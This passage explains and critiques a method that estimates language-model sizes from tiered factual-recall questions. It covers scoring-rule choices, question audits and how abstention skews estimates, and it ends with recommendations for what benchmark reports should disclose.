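Li sorted the questions into tiers according to which of six "landmark" models answer them correctly. The landmarks range from Qwen 2.5 with 0.5 billion parameters to Gemini 3.1 Pro. A question belongs to the third tier, for example, if the third landmark answers it correctly and the second doesn't. The last tier holds questions that no landmark answers correctly.

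This procedure largely determines the slope of the line in advance. If the sorting worked perfectly, the smallest landmark would correctly answer the questions in one of the seven tiers, the next landmark those in two, and so on up to five for the trillion-parameter Kimi K2.5. The landmarks' scores would then rise by 57 points over a 2,000-fold increase in size, or about 17 points per tenfold increase. The fitted slope is 15.9. The small scatter of the other models around the line is still evidence, because the sorting doesn't require a Llama or Gemma model to answer the same questions correctly as a Qwen model of its size.

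Li also dropped about 15% of the candidate questions because a smaller landmark had answered correctly where a larger one had failed, treating this as a sign of ambiguity. Unequal coverage would produce the same pattern, so the filter probably removed some of the evidence against the assumption the method depends on. Faulty reference answers also ended up in the top tiers, as expected from the earlier calculation. When Li corrected five answers, all five questions moved from the seventh tier to the fifth.

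The first version of the paper estimated that GPT-5.5 has 9.7 trillion parameters. Sturb and LawrenceC (2026), in *Sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes*, reran the analysis and found that the code raised negative tier scores to zero, contrary to the paper's description. That version deducted a point for each wrong answer, so raising the scores mostly helped small models, which guess often. They also flagged 131 questions as ambiguous or wrong. Correcting both problems cut the estimate to about 1.5 trillion.

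Li replied with size estimates for GPT-5.5 that ranged from 1.9 to 10.4 trillion parameters, depending on the scoring rule and calibration models, and conceded that "no single point estimate is honest". The quality of the fit isn't enough to choose between them. Among the versions fitted to all the open models, one rule gave 8.3 trillion with an R² of 0.920, and dropping the penalty gave 7.6 trillion with an R² of 0.908. Sturb and LawrenceC tried a smaller penalty that fitted better, with an R² of 0.925, but the sizes it gave for closed models seemed too low to them.

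The current version has no penalty for wrong answers, which removes one arbitrary choice but lets a model's willingness to guess directly affect its estimated size. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 21.5 points below Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a gap that would make it a twentieth of the size on the fitted line. Li found that Claude Sonnet 4 refused 85% of the fifth-tier questions, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused 15%, and treats the estimates for cautious models as lower bounds. Comparisons between developers have the same problem. GPT-5.5's estimated size is almost nine times that of Claude Opus 4.7, but GPT-5.5 was also much more willing to guess on AA-Omniscience.

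In the author's checks, the predictions for left-out models were within a factor of two for 72% of the open models and a factor of three for 86%. Removing 89 questions that an automated audit flagged raised R² from 0.900 to 0.910 and changed the estimates for leading closed models by less than 5%, so bad questions matter much less than the scoring rule.

Li also tested whether newer models know more than older ones of the same size. Newer models improve quickly on reasoning tests, but their gain in factual recall was 0.13 points a month, too small to distinguish from zero. Sturb and LawrenceC got the same result in every variation they tried. The lack of a trend is the best support for the method, because large changes over time in how well developers cover rare facts would probably have produced one. This evidence covers only open models, and it does not test for differences between developers.

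The method can tell a 10-billion-parameter model from a trillion-parameter one, but it can't determine which of two leading closed models is larger. Across ten open models, size explained 90% of the variance in SimpleQA scores, so a higher score on an ordinary benchmark often just means that the model is larger and probably trained on more text.

### What a benchmark report should disclose

- The shares of correct, partially correct, wrong and abstaining responses. Ideally, these come from a run in which the model may abstain, with accuracy from another run in which it must answer.

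- The origin of the questions and the rule for screening them, including which models the makers used and how many questions they dropped. Scores on a random sample of unscreened questions would show how much the screening matters.

- The spread of relevant document counts in at least one open corpus, with accuracy for each band. Makers of a private benchmark can publish this without revealing any questions.

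- An audit of the reference answers that samples the hardest questions most heavily, since screening concentrates errors there.

- The date on which any questions became public, and each model's gap between public and private questions.

- The prompt, grader, reasoning effort and number of runs, with the same settings behind every figure for a model. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, a note said that its scores were the maximum at any effort, as reported in Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026). If a developer takes the best accuracy from one setting and the lowest hallucination rate from another, the pair describes a model that nobody can use.

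- The response to every question from every model. Stanford AIMS Lab's *IKP* page provides this for Li's test and 170 models, which is enough for an outsider to leave out one developer at a time, change the scoring rule or calculate a paired margin of error.
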